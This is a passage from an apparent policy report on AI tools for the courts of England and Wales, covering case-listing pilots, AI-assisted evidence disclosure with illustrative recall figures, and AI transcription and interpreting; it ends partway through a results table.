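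I think the tiers are a reasonable choice. A precise score would imply measurements that nobody can make, and judges would have to keep departing from it. But tiers give a tool little guidance on choosing between two cases in the same tier, and with more than 80,000 open cases, it will face that choice often. Software can easily store a tier and a type of date, and it can check whether a trial is due to last more than five days, but the judge has to decide whether delay would have an "exceptional impact" on a witness.

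Prediction is also hard to separate from priority. Judges who over-list must now consider how likely each case is to be ineffective or to settle before trial, which a predictive tool would estimate. They must also consider what happens to the people in a case that the court doesn't reach. A Resident Judge can also set up a "Short Trial Court" for cases with a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial, and list them earlier than their tier would suggest. A prediction would then move one case ahead of another that the judges consider more urgent, though this may be sensible, since a quick guilty plea frees a slot for someone else.

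### The tool and its pilots

Ministers announced the AI tool on 24 February 2026, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026). They said pilots had begun in Preston and Isleworth, and that the tool would give listing officers more information about how long cases are likely to take. They did not name a supplier in the statement, or explain what kind of model the tool uses or what data it is trained on.

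The Leveson review says that it drew on technology in the National Health Service. The comparison makes sense up to a point, since hospitals also have to predict how long an operation will take and which patients won't turn up. But most patients want their operation, whereas a guilty defendant on bail may prefer to wait. If defendants or their lawyers learn which factors lead the tool to predict a long trial, some may use that knowledge to try to delay their cases.

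Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, said she had tried the tool and found it "seriously exciting", the Law Gazette reported. In March, in a written answer to a parliamentary question, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, Sackman (2026) said HMCTS would look at administrative effort, the timeliness, consistency and accuracy of listing, how much work staff have to redo, the use of court capacity, and the views of users and judges. She expected the government to publish an evaluation only if it went ahead with the tool. The public might therefore learn nothing from a failed pilot, and might see evidence of a successful one only after ministers had decided to expand it. In June the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for AI pilots in the Crown Court to be thoroughly evaluated and the results published, according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown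 Court*.

That month, in the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, ministers also described a new AI tool that judges were planning to use to identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. It is unclear whether this is the February tool with more functions or a different one. Identifying trial-ready cases is the harder and more valuable of the two tasks. Grouping similar cases may not need AI, because the court already knows the charges. London courts planned to start "blitz" sessions in April, hearing many similar cases together, beginning with assaults on emergency workers.

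The judges have sounded more cautious than the ministers. In July the Judiciary of England and Wales wrote that it was working with HMCTS to "explore" how AI could assist listing decisions. *UK's new judicial national listing framework to utilize artificial intelligence* (So, 2026) had reported in March that the framework would use AI, but the final rules don't mention AI. They do allow the Senior Presiding Judge to require lawyers to supply information in a structured form, which an AI tool would need.

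A national system could take years even if the pilots go well. HMCTS has been planning to buy a separate scheduling product for the civil and family courts and the larger tribunals. Under its provisional timetable, it would invite bids in November 2025, start using the product in August 2027 and finish the changeover in July 2028.

### What could go wrong

Poor data is the most immediate problem. If the records don't show that a witness has moved abroad, a tool will give a confident but useless answer. The checklist in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial PTPH Guide* (2026) starts with whether the judge has enough information to make a listing decision. Software needs the same information in machine-readable form. The new framework should improve the records, but slowly. Cases already open on 1 October get a tier only when they next come before a judge, and the 77 Crown Court centres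 have until mid-2027 to publish their local listing plans. For now, developers have to train their models mostly on records from the old system, with its local terms and habits.

Those records could also lead a model to repeat bad practice. If a court has used drugs trials as its spares for years, many of them will have been recorded as ineffective because they never got a courtroom. A model trained only on the outcomes would rate drugs trials as unreliable and recommend them as spares, and the next year's records would seem to confirm the rating. Developers can avoid this if the records separate trials that weren't ready from trials that were ready but had no courtroom. The new rules help because they require courts to monitor why trials are ineffective. They also make it less likely that the same trial will be a spare repeatedly, because a court that doesn't reach a trial with a flexible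 date should give it a fixed date next time, as far as practicable.

The tool could also affect judicial independence, because ministers are supplying it, busy judges may come to accept its suggestions by default, and whoever designs it decides what counts as a good list. Nobody proposes that ministers should choose which case a judge hears, and Sackman promised human oversight, with ways to identify, challenge and correct errors before any wider use. The judges put the human impact of delay first, but none of the pilot's published criteria measures it. A tool that kept courtrooms full by favouring short, reliable trials could do well on court capacity while traumatised witnesses waited longer. HMCTS could guard against this by checking how waiting times change in each tier, and by recording how often judges reject the tool's suggestions and why.

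Listing also now has national rules that courts must follow. When the senior judiciary endorsed guidelines in 1993, the National Audit Office noted that these could not be mandatory, because listing is a judicial function. Judges made the current rules themselves, as law, so it is much easier to argue that a tool respects judicial independence if it follows those rules than if it applies a minister's targets.

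Finally, some trials fail for reasons that better scheduling can't fix, such as a missing barrister, broken heating or a sick witness. A tool might warn that a trial is likely to lack a barrister, but more barristers would still have to be trained. Getting prisoners to court on time requires better transport, and the government's plans include a new oversight body and permission for prison vans to use bus lanes. Better predictions would let a court use the empty room for another trial, provided that one was ready and had its own barrister.

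## Can AI sift the evidence for police and prosecutors?

AI can greatly reduce the amount of digital material that police and prosecutors have to read, but it will miss some items that would have helped a defendant. Ministers have said how many hours they expect the tools to save, but not how much the tools miss. In July 2026 they nevertheless agreed to change the rules so that nobody has to look at every item, because doing so is impossible in the largest cases.

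### What the law requires

Before 1996, judge-made common law required prosecutors to pass on material that helped the defence. Some failed to, which led to a series of serious miscarriages of justice. Parliament then passed the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, which still governs disclosure. The Home Office describes the process in *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (CP 1601), the government's response to Leveson's chapter on disclosure and Jonathan Fisher's earlier review of the subject.

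The police must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry about the alleged burglar, including any that point away from him, and keep what they find. They then decide what is relevant. The Code of Practice under the Act defines this very broadly, as anything that appears to have some bearing on the offence, the suspect or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could have no impact on the case. The prosecution will use some of the relevant material as evidence, and a disclosure officer lists the rest on two schedules, one of which is for sensitive items, such as the name of an informant. The defence normally receives only the other schedule.

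The officer also points out anything that might meet the disclosure test, and certifies that she has shown the prosecutor everything she should. The prosecutor then decides whether each item might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or assisting the defence. A text message that puts the man in another town that night would meet this test. The defence receives any item that does, unless a judge agrees that the public interest requires secrecy.

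Prosecutors must keep asking that question as the case develops. Suppose the man says in his defence statement that he went to the house to collect a lawnmower he had lent the owner. Messages about a lawnmower, which seemed irrelevant in January, may now be the most important items in the case. Software trained in January to find relevant material would have learned to ignore these messages.

### Too much to read

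Parliament wrote these rules when a case file often fitted in a box. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025) reported that the largest case at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud, had 48 million documents. One person working 1,600 hours a year would need 250 years to spend 30 seconds on each.

Ordinary cases have the same problem on a smaller scale. Fisher cites an estimate of 7.4 digital devices per home, each of which can hold thousands of items that might matter. The average fraud case contains more than four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* (2026). The police may have a backlog of around 20,000 devices to analyse at any one time.

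Police also do much of this work on cases that the CPS then decides not to take further. The same press release cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours on disclosure and case files for such cases in 2022/23. That is roughly a year's full-time work for 306 officers. Fisher used this figure, and people told him it was probably too low.

Leveson bases his warning of "disaster" on these volumes. He told Law360 that "there isn't a copper in the world" who could go through it all, and he thinks the backlog will keep growing unless prosecutors learn to search the material properly. He is plainly right about the SFO's largest case. AI is a less obvious remedy in the magistrates' courts, where Fisher heard that police, prosecutors and defence lawyers frequently break the disclosure rules, and that courts have to adjourn cases as a result. Some officers he met did not know whether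 the disclosure test was objective or a matter of their own opinion, and they need training more than software.

Fisher considered avoiding the problem by giving the defence everything, which lawyers call handing over "the keys to the warehouse". He rejected this option because it would require a different philosophy of justice, new data protection law and much more public money. The defence would also have to sift the same 48 million documents.

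### What Fisher and Leveson proposed

Fisher heard from more than 200 people and made 45 recommendations. He would keep the 1996 test but change how people apply it. He wants the Code to say that investigators and prosecutors can use technology to find material and have no duty to read every item. He also says officers should stop writing a detailed description of each item. For large collections, part of the schedule could consist of metadata that a computer already holds, such as the date, sender and file type.

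He proposed an Intensive Disclosure Regime for the heaviest cases. The prosecution would explain in detail how it had set up its software, the defence would have to say whether it agreed with the search methods, and a judge would settle any disputes at a special hearing.

Leveson supported that regime and went further on AI. In his overview he recommends AI summaries for disclosure schedules without mentioning any tests, but in his full recommendation (84) he says the police and prosecutors should use them only after "successful pilots and a positive evaluation". He set a similar condition for AI summaries of the initial prosecution case (86), so the criticism that he wanted untested tools doesn't apply to either proposal.

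He also wants AI to support charging decisions, though he doesn't describe such a tool in the overview. Prosecutors ask whether there is enough reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. AI could help more easily with the first question. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police could give to language models within five years. One is to compare a witness statement with the "points to prove" for an offence and report the gaps. In a burglary case, for example, the prosecution has to show that the suspect entered as a trespasser. A tool might flag, before the file reached the CPS, that nobody had asked the householder whether the suspect had permission to enter.

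Leveson's plans to end redaction before charge and abolish the rebuttable presumption would remove work altogether. The 2020 changes to the official guidelines introduced the presumption for categories of material that often help the defence, such as custody records and logs of emergency calls. It was meant to ensure that officers listed such items and prosecutors saw them, but the Home Office analysed case files and found that it causes a large part of the redaction burden.

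### How the tools work

The simplest tool is a keyword search. An officer types "crowbar" and the software returns every item that contains the word. This is quick and easy to explain in court, but it misses the spelling "crow bar", photographs of a crowbar, and messages from a friend who calls it "the stick".

A classifier learns from people's decisions instead. Reviewers read a sample of the items and mark each as useful or not. The software identifies which words and other features go with each mark, then scores the unread items, and people read the highest-scoring ones first. Civil lawyers call this predictive coding. *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (Eddison-Cook, 2026) describes a version called continuous active learning, in which each new human decision updates the model, so the ranking keeps changing as people read. Such a model could learn about the lawnmower once reviewers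 did, but it could equally learn their mistakes.

A large language model can start without any examples from the case. An officer might ask it to describe each item in a sentence for the schedule, or to find everything that bears on where the man was that night. The model is more likely than a keyword search to identify what "the stick" refers to. But its answer can change with the wording of the request, and the same request can produce different answers on different days.

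Summaries are also harder to test than classifications. If a classifier marks a message as irrelevant and an experienced prosecutor disagrees, a tester can count that as an error. But two good prosecutors might write quite different summaries of the same message thread, so, as Calder and colleagues point out, there is no correct answer to compare the machine's version with. A tester can still check a summary for false statements, but deciding whether it left out something important takes judgement.

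Redaction software looks for names, addresses, telephone numbers and faces, and covers them. Text is easier to redact than video, where the software has to follow a bystander's face from frame to frame and one missed frame can identify her.

### How much would a tool miss?

In an invented example, the police hold 100,000 items from several phones, and 200 of them meet the disclosure test. A classifier picks out 1,900 items for people to read, and 190 of those meet the test. Its *recall*, the share of disclosable items that it finds, is 190 out of 200, or 95%. Its *precision*, the share of the items it picks that are disclosable, is 190 out of 1,900, or 10%.

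People therefore read 1,900 items instead of 100,000. At 30 seconds each, that takes 16 hours instead of 833. But the 98,100 items that nobody reads include ten that the defence should have had.

Low recall can put an innocent person in prison. Reviewers can raise recall by reading further down the list, but this usually lowers precision, so they waste more time on irrelevant material.

| Where people stop reading (illustrative) | Recall | Precision | Items read | Hours | Disclosable items missed |
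|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 40% | 400 | 3 | 40 |
| Later | 95% | 10% | 1,900 | 16 | 10 |
| Much later | 99% | 2% | 9,900 | 83 | 2 |
| At the end | 100%, if readers make no mistakes | 0.2% | 100,000 | 833 | 0 |

Going from 95% to 99% recall finds eight more items and takes 67 more hours. Those hours are worth spending if one of the items is an alibi, but all eight might repeat what the defence already has, and nobody can know until someone has read them.

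A supplier who quotes only "accuracy" hides this choice. A tool that rejected all 100,000 items would be right 99.8% of the time but find nothing. The tool with 95% recall would look worse because it would be right 98.3% of the time. In the PROBabLE Futures project's submission, *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, Lawal and Oswald (2025) mention American court software with a claimed accuracy of 98% to 99% and advise caution about any such overall figure.

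Recall is also hard to measure in a live case, because the missed items are among those nobody has read. People could check a random sample of the unread items, but in the example only ten of the 98,100 are disclosable, so a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. A sample with no disclosable items would also be consistent with as many as 290 missed items, or a recall of only 40%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, people would have to read about 25,000 items, which would defeat most of the purpose of using the tool.

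A better method is to test the tool beforehand on old cases in which people read everything. This gives a proper estimate of how much the tool misses, though the estimate may not hold for a new case with different slang and issues. The test would also show how often the people missed something. Officers who read hundreds of messages a day miss things too, so the fair comparison is with their performance. Fisher complained that the system collects too little data on disclosure to assess how well the present arrangements work, so there isn't yet a good figure for human performance.

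In the largest cases, the alternative to an AI search is often no search at all. Calder and colleagues give the example of software that searches a huge collection of video for a "person on a bicycle". It may miss some frames, but if a manual search would have taken weeks, the police might never have looked. That seems a strong argument for using AI on material that would otherwise go unexamined. The argument is much weaker where the police have one phone and a few thousand messages, which an officer could read in a few days.

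### What the government agreed to

The Home Office published the government's response on 14 July 2026. The table gives the parts that concern AI or work AI might do.

| Proposal | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to read every item (Fisher 7) | Agreed | Amend the Code |
| Metadata schedules (Fisher 9) | Agreed | Amend the Code |
| AI summaries for schedules (Fisher 8, Leveson 84) | Supported, with changes | Pilot in phases |
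| A forum on disclosure technology (Fisher 1) | Agreed, with changes | Map the existing groups first |
| A protocol on the ethical use of AI (Fisher 2) | Agreed | Write it with judges and both sides' lawyers |
| Central buying of police technology (Fisher 3) | Agreed | Set up a national buying service |
| Less redaction before charge (Fisher 11 and 12) | Aim supported | Automate it, and study a simpler process |
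| Abolish the rebuttable presumption (Leveson 81) | Accepted in part | Wait for two pilots |
| Explain the tools in each Crown Court case, and certify their set-up (Fisher 24) | Accepted in principle, without personal certificates | More work on the details |
| AI summaries of the initial prosecution case (Leveson 86) | Accepted | Evaluate a pilot |
| Search terms from the defence (Leveson 87) | Principle accepted | Ask the judges and the committee that writes the court rules |
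| Intensive Disclosure Regime (Fisher 22 and 30–34, Leveson 90) | Benefits recognised | Explore a pilot |

The government agreed that software may help at three points: finding relevant material, picking out what might meet the disclosure test, and reviewing that selection when it is large. It does not expect people to read every item in every case at any of these points, so software could reject a message, or even select one, without anybody opening it. Eddison-Cook, a solicitor at Peters & Peters, wrote that prosecutors would now have official approval to identify material "without any human review". This is right about individual items, but wrong if it means that no human is involved. The government also wrote that technology is "not a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment". The officer and the prosecutor keep their duties, and under Fisher's proposal the defence can object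 to the method.

It is hard to see how a prosecutor can exercise judgement over a message she has never seen. She can only judge the method: the choice of tool, the point at which people stop reading and the size of the sample they check. Those are questions about recall, the share of relevant material that is found, and the government did not set a minimum for it. The new forum is supposed to agree how to measure accuracy.

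The firmest promises on testing are for the tools used for schedules, which the agencies must validate "in operational conditions" before using them more widely. The protocol will cover testing and record-keeping for AI in general, so that others can audit what the software did. It will build on the joint procedure that police chiefs and the CPS already have for using AI in investigations.

Fisher also wanted an officer to certify, in each case, that colleagues had set up the software correctly and used it competently. Police and prosecutors raised concerns about personal certificates, and ministers preferred to rely on each organisation's general assurance process. That would save paperwork, but a process that shows a tool works well on average may miss the more likely kind of mistake, such as an officer forgetting to include the WhatsApp messages in a particular case.

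The legal changes are smaller than the Home Office suggested when its press release spoke of "legislating to allow the use of AI". The disclosure test in the 1996 Act will stay the same. The government plans to amend the Code of Practice. It would also change the Attorney General's guidelines to make clear that the test is objective, and it may ask for new court rules on search terms. Eddison-Cook thinks some of the new Code will just formalise what lawyers already do in large cases, and he expects AI tools to be used in live cases before the new rules are ready.

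### Redaction and the presumption

Leveson and ministers chose different remedies for the problem of redaction. Fisher suggested a "data bubble", similar to Leveson's idea, in which the police and the CPS could share unredacted files. The Home Office replied that this would need significant changes to data protection law, the Human Rights Act and the law of confidentiality, so it is helping forces to buy AI instead. Most forces now have software that redacts text, and the government is helping them adopt tools for audio and video.

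Lord Katz, who answers for the government in the House of Lords, told another peer in a letter that such tools sometimes cut the time needed to redact video by up to 60% (Katz, 2026). If all 43 forces used the audio and video tools, they could save a million hours a year, according to the government announcement *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Both figures describe the best case. A minister estimated, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Crown Prosecution Service*, that police would save over 200,000 hours if they did not redact cases that go no further than the CPS. That needs no AI, but the police would have to know in advance which cases those are, or send the files unredacted as Leveson suggests. Fisher had heard that the law already lets officers redact far less than they do, so clearer guidance might achieve some of this saving without a new Act.

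Ministers were also reluctant to abolish the rebuttable presumption. They worried that officers would overlook material that the defence should have, and that trials would fail as a result. Merseyside and Cheshire are testing a simpler approach in domestic abuse cases, and forces in the South East are testing a shorter list of categories. The Home Office says early signs from the first pilot suggest that police and prosecutors are saving time, but it gives no figures. If the list of categories is shortened, reviewers will depend more on AI or whatever other method they use to search the remaining material. Ministers would be wise to measure the AI tools' recall before they shorten the list everywhere.

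### What the trials have found

PoliceAI, a national centre that the government launched in June 2026, will run the main trials of disclosure tools. It has £75 million over three years, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* reports that up to ten forces will take part in the first pilots during 2026–27. The forecast saving of six million hours a year by 2028 covers all of PoliceAI's work, not just disclosure. The Home Office hopes to extend automatic summaries to every force in 2027, which would leave very little time to evaluate the pilots and act on the results.

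Ministers point to a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and the suspect soon pleaded guilty. This shows that the software is fast and can find strong evidence. Disclosure is harder because the police have to find everything that helps the defence, whereas one good clip may be enough to secure a guilty plea, even if the software misses ten others. After a guilty plea, usually nobody goes back to check what was missed. In 2024 the chief constable of Avon and Somerset Police approved a pilot of Söze, an Australian program that searches messages, calls and documents and looks for links between suspects. Lewis Nedas' *AI in disclosure* presumes that the police could use it for disclosure too.

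Leveson recommended AI for drafting police witness statements, Szaniszlo reports, and Hertfordshire Constabulary had already tried it. Officers interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video, and a tool called ADA transcribed the interview and drafted a statement in two or three minutes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's independent study, *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (2025), found that the drafts contained small errors, omissions and words that witnesses don't normally use. The tool helped officers who had difficulty writing statements, but experienced officers wrote better ones without it. Extra checking used up some of the time it saved.

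In one draft, ADA described a woman as of average height with brown hair, though nobody in the interview had described her. An invented detail can do harm even if an officer spots it. The faulty draft is unused material, so it belongs on the schedule. Calder and colleagues explain that a defence barrister could then use it to suggest that the witness has changed her story. If nobody spots the invented detail, it may make a weak case look strong enough to charge.

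Hertfordshire had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement, which gave its disclosure officer and the CPS more work. Lawal and Oswald had told Leveson about the same effect in a police trial of automatic transcription. The police produced statements faster, but the errors and corrections left prosecutors with more unused material to review. Lawal and Oswald do not name the force, which may well have been Hertfordshire, and Oswald also co-wrote the paper with Calder, so the two accounts should probably not count as separate evidence. Either way, the police saved time by giving the CPS more work. The agencies' separate budgets already cause delay in the same way.

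Some of this will improve. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird tested only the first version of ADA and expected the next one to be better, and language models have advanced a good deal since. Fewer errors would mean fewer corrected drafts. But there is still no agreement on which drafts and prompts the police must keep and list. If they have to list every question an officer types into a language model, a tool meant to shorten the schedule could make it longer. The protocol on AI could settle this, and should do so before the summaries reach every force.

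### Can the defence check?

The defence has always had to trust prosecutors to some extent, because they decide what to disclose, and now it must trust their AI tools too. To challenge a disclosure decision, Eddison-Cook writes, a defence lawyer may need to know what a classifier learned from, how someone prompted a language model, and whether a person made the final choice at all. A large firm with a wealthy client can hire an expert to find out, but a legal aid solicitor usually can't. Lawal and Oswald warn of a "two-tiered" system in which the result depends on who can afford the better software. Defence lawyers who spoke to Law360 broadly accepted Leveson's proposals on AI, but they pointed to a series of past disclosure failures and doubted whether prosecutors understood their own tools.

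Fisher suggested giving defence firms licences for the software that investigators buy. The government did not promise this in its reply, though it will include defence lawyers in one of the new forum's two groups. Eddison-Cook welcomes their inclusion but thinks it is no replacement for independent technical experts. He suggests, among other things, a single expert for both sides, who would explain to the court how the prosecution used its tools and whether it used them properly. He admits that this would be expensive if courts did it often. It might suit the small number of cases that would enter the Intensive Disclosure Regime.

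Leveson's recommendation on search terms is the easiest check available, and it is stronger than it first looks because he would have the prosecution disclose "the results of those searches", apparently whether or not each result meets the statutory test. The alleged burglar's solicitor could ask for every message containing "lawnmower" and read them herself, including any that the prosecution thought unimportant. But a common word might return thousands of messages, many of them private and about other people, and somebody would have to redact them. Police and prosecutors have already warned the Home Office about extra work and delay, and the Home Office wants judges to make sure that requests are necessary and proportionate. If judges allow only narrow searches, the defence will struggle to discover what the software missed.

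## Can AI transcribe and interpret what is said in court?

AI can transcribe clear speech well enough to help courts if someone checks the important passages against the recording. Interpreting is harder, and a mistake can do harm before anyone notices it. In a mock trial in English and Romanian that researchers described in April 2026, the software left out some questions and turned others into nonsense.

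### Who can get a transcript now

The Crown Court records its hearings, but contractors usually transcribe a recording only when someone orders a transcript. Victims have paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for transcripts, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*. From spring 2027, victims in Crown Court cases will be able to request the judge's sentencing remarks free of charge.

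Magistrates' courts don't routinely record hearings. If the alleged burglar's case stays there and the magistrates convict him, the only record of what the householder said under questioning is the notes people took. Under Leveson's plan to record these hearings and limit appeals, the man might ask permission to appeal on the ground that the magistrates misunderstood what makes someone a trespasser. A judge could decide whether to let him appeal by reading a transcript of a few minutes of the hearing, provided they covered the disputed point.

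AI suits this job well because not every shoplifting case needs a perfect transcript. Software could produce a rough transcript of the whole hearing, the lawyers could search it for the disputed passage, and a person could correct that passage against the recording. The Irish courts are starting to use AI in much the same way. Their tool helps judges and staff find one exchange in, for example, a five-hour recording, but they must check its output against the audio, as TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports. The Irish courts will still buy their formal transcripts from outside suppliers.

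### How to count mistakes

Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words it got wrong (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions). Then they divide by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Word error rate treats every word as equally important. Suppose a witness says, "Well, um, I mean, er, you know, I did not, um, see him, er, take the, um, bag." Ten of those 18 words are fillers. Dropping all ten gives an error rate of 56% but makes the transcript easier to read, while dropping only "not" gives an error rate of 6% and reverses the witness's meaning.

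The rate also doesn't measure whether the software identified the right speaker. A transcript can be badly wrong even if every word is correct, for example if it attributes a barrister's suggestion to the witness.

The Irish courts worried that their system would struggle with strong accents and local expressions, so they tested it on recordings from around the country. People checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors. The courts reported an error rate of 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is slightly under 2%. Poor sound quality caused far more trouble than accents did.

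A two per cent error rate is good, but it would still leave many errors in a long hearing. At 128 words a minute, five hours of continuous speech would come to 38,400 words, of which about 770 would be wrong. Most of those errors would probably be harmless, but some could be a missing "not" or a wrong date. The error rate doesn't measure how many errors change the meaning, so a court choosing a system should also count those.

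### What the Justice Transcribe pilots show

The Ministry of Justice has built a tool, Justice Transcribe, which transcribes speech and turns it into notes and summaries. Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, a tribunal, have piloted it to transcribe hearings live so that they don't have to write everything down. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* reports less paperwork and quicker preparation of decisions. It doesn't say how many judges took part, how accurate the transcripts were or how much time the tool saved, so readers can't tell how large the benefit was.

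The evidence for the criminal courts should come from research that ministers commissioned in April 2026. HMCTS will test the tool's accuracy on Crown Court proceedings, the Law Gazette reported. The Ministry said the tool would have to meet "required accuracy standards" but did not say what they were. A Crown Court trial may well be a harder test than a tribunal hearing, because more people speak, from different parts of a larger room.

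Many more figures are available for the Probation Service, where over 12,000 officers have the tool, according to the Justice AI Unit's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. In an early pilot there, the Justice AI Unit found that the tool cut note-taking time by 75%, and staff rated it 4.5 out of 5. The tool summarised 1.2 million meetings in under ten months, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe report 29 July 2026* (2026). The report also estimates that this saved about 200,000 hours, but officials assumed, rather than measured, a saving of ten minutes per meeting.

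The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe report 2 June 2026* (2026) describes the forecast saving of 450,000 hours a year as "not a measure of observed time saved". Spread over 12,000 probation officers, it would be a worthwhile saving of about 37 hours each a year, or roughly one working week. But it is weak evidence about transcription in court, because a probation meeting usually involves two people talking in a small room, and the officer can correct the notes from memory.

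Summaries also carry more risk than transcripts. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription tools is damaging the integrity of their documents and poses "significant risks" for the family courts. Police in Hertfordshire had a related problem when software added an invented description to a witness statement. If a court keeps the recording, someone can catch this kind of mistake, but only by listening to it.

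### Six barristers at Southwark

In September 2026, Judge Nicholas Rimmer let all six barristers in a case at Southwark Crown Court record the proceedings themselves instead of taking notes by hand (Rose, 2026, *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*). They needed his permission because recording a hearing without it is contempt of court. They told him they wanted to concentrate on the evidence, which included many technical exhibits, and still have an accurate note to work from.

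Rimmer called his decision "something of a leap into uncharted territory". He said he made it only because the Crown Court, unlike courts in countries such as Australia, doesn't reliably provide instant daily transcripts. He expected recording to make barristers more productive and their statements about the evidence more accurate.

He set strict conditions. The barristers may use the recordings only for their work on the trial, may not pass them on, and must delete them as soon as practicable after it ends. They can transcribe the recordings offline on the device itself, or use one outside service, Plaud.ai, if they encrypt the recording, keep it out of cloud storage and delete it from the service straight afterwards. They must not let anyone use the recordings to train a large language model.

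The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it shows that courts can benefit from speech recognition without a national system. It also shows why a shared transcript would be better. If six barristers each make their own recordings, they may end up with slightly different versions of the same answer, and the court would have to check its own recording to settle any dispute.

### Why interpreters matter, and what happens without one

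Suppose the alleged burglar speaks Romanian and little English. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles him to a free interpreter if he can't understand or speak the language of the court. This right covers other people's evidence as well as his own, because if he can't follow what the householder says about the lawnmower, he can't tell his barrister that she has it wrong.

A court interpreter works in two ways. While the lawyers and the judge talk to each other in English, she whispers a translation to the defendant, which is called simultaneous interpreting. When someone questions him, she normally waits for each question or answer to finish before translating it, which is called consecutive interpreting.

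Courts can't always get an interpreter. In 2023, more than 12,000 requests for language services went unfilled and 618 trials were ineffective because no interpreter was available, according to Ministry of Justice data cited in Counsel's *disconnect the state of court language services*. The article warns that official data do not match what lawyers see in the criminal courts. Even if all 618 trials had been in the Crown Court, they would equal only about 8% of the roughly 7,500 trials it now has to relist each year. Baroness Coussins, a vice-president of the Chartered Institute of Linguists, told the House of Lords that failing to use qualified interpreters often leads to adjournments (Parallel Parliament's *Crown Court Criminal Case Backlog Debate* (2025)).

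Hearings sometimes go ahead without an interpreter. *Court Watchers Expose a Wild West* (2024), from the National Register of Public Service Interpreters (NRPSI), describes observers' reports of 104 cases in which the court provided no interpreter for someone who needed one. One defence lawyer told a client that it was better to go ahead than to wait. A judge typed into Google Translate and tried to have her laptop read out the translation, but the sound didn't work and the defendant couldn't understand the written version.

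Ministers have pointed out that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible wrongful convictions, knew of no miscarriage of justice due to interpreting as of July 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report)* (2025)). This is only mildly reassuring, because a defendant who misunderstood a hearing may never find out what he missed, and magistrates' courts usually have no recording to check.

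### How software interprets

Interpreting software often transcribes speech, translates the text and reads the translation aloud. Downie, writing for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, calls this the cascade model. Some newer systems go more directly from speech in one language to speech in another.

An early mistake in a cascade can be hard to spot. Suppose a witness says, "I can't remember hitting him," and the software transcribes "can't" as "can". It may then translate the wrong sentence accurately and read it out clearly. A human interpreter who wasn't sure what she had heard could ask the witness to repeat it. If transcription and translation each got 95% of sentences right, and their errors were unrelated, about 90% of sentences would come through both steps correctly.

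Daniela Ford, who teaches translation technology at University College London, told the House of Lords Public Services Committee's inquiry *Interpreting and Translation Services in the Courts* (2024) that many translation systems block offensive words. Those words may be the evidence in a trial about threats. She also said that machine translations often look good but contain terrible mistakes that only a skilled linguist would spot.

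### What Leveson asked for

Leveson wants the courts to monitor shortages of interpreters and to pilot simultaneous interpretation by AI. He says that if the contracts allow it, AI "ought then to be deployed" whenever a court can't get an interpreter. Courts could also use it at preliminary and similar hearings, but he rules it out for trials and sentencing.

Leveson's overview doesn't say what results the pilot would need before the software goes into use. Read literally, his proposal would put it into use whatever the pilot found, though he can hardly have meant that. The contracts shouldn't be much of an obstacle. The Ministry of Justice scheduled new ones to start in October 2026, and Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, said they would require suppliers to work with the Ministry on AI. She also described a trial of AI interpreting in prisons, according to Slator's *Interpreting and language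 services in the courts Public Services Committee report*, which covered around 100 languages, ended in August 2025 and was being evaluated with help from Lancaster University.

### How accurate is it?

Shaun Yates, of London Metropolitan University, criticised these proposals a week after Leveson published them. He quotes accuracy scores from Leveson's own sources of 80% for Spanish, 57% for Vietnamese and 6% at the bottom of the range. He cites Part II for the scores but doesn't say who ran the tests, when, on which system, or what counted as accurate. An 80% score could mean very different things depending on whether it counts words or whole sentences, and whether the software was translating text or speech. Without those details, the scores are weak evidence about the software courts could buy in 2026.

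In 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) tested speech-to-speech translation software on recordings from its 2024 assembly, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Professional interpreters and teachers of interpreting marked passages of one or two sentences as good (1), poor (0.5) or unacceptable (0). The average score was 46%, and only one passage in 90 reached the pass mark of 75%. The software was sometimes 32 seconds behind the speaker. The test was hard because the testers deliberately picked recordings with difficult accents, figures and acronyms, but the six languages are among the best supported in the world. The WHO's staff recommended using the software only internally, among people who know the languages being spoken.

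In *AI, technology and the spoken word*, Braun and Singureanu (2026) describe that test and their own, which is much closer to what Leveson proposes. At the University of Surrey, they staged mock court hearings in English and Romanian, with opening speeches, cross-examination and closing speeches. They gave the software 400 legal terms and some names in advance. They then marked its output by hand, deducting a full point for a serious error, half a point for an ordinary one and a quarter of a point for a minor one.

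| What the software did | Who would mainly rely on it | Points lost per 100 words | Of which omissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Romanian, simultaneous | A defendant following the hearing | 6.4 | 0.2 | 93.6% |
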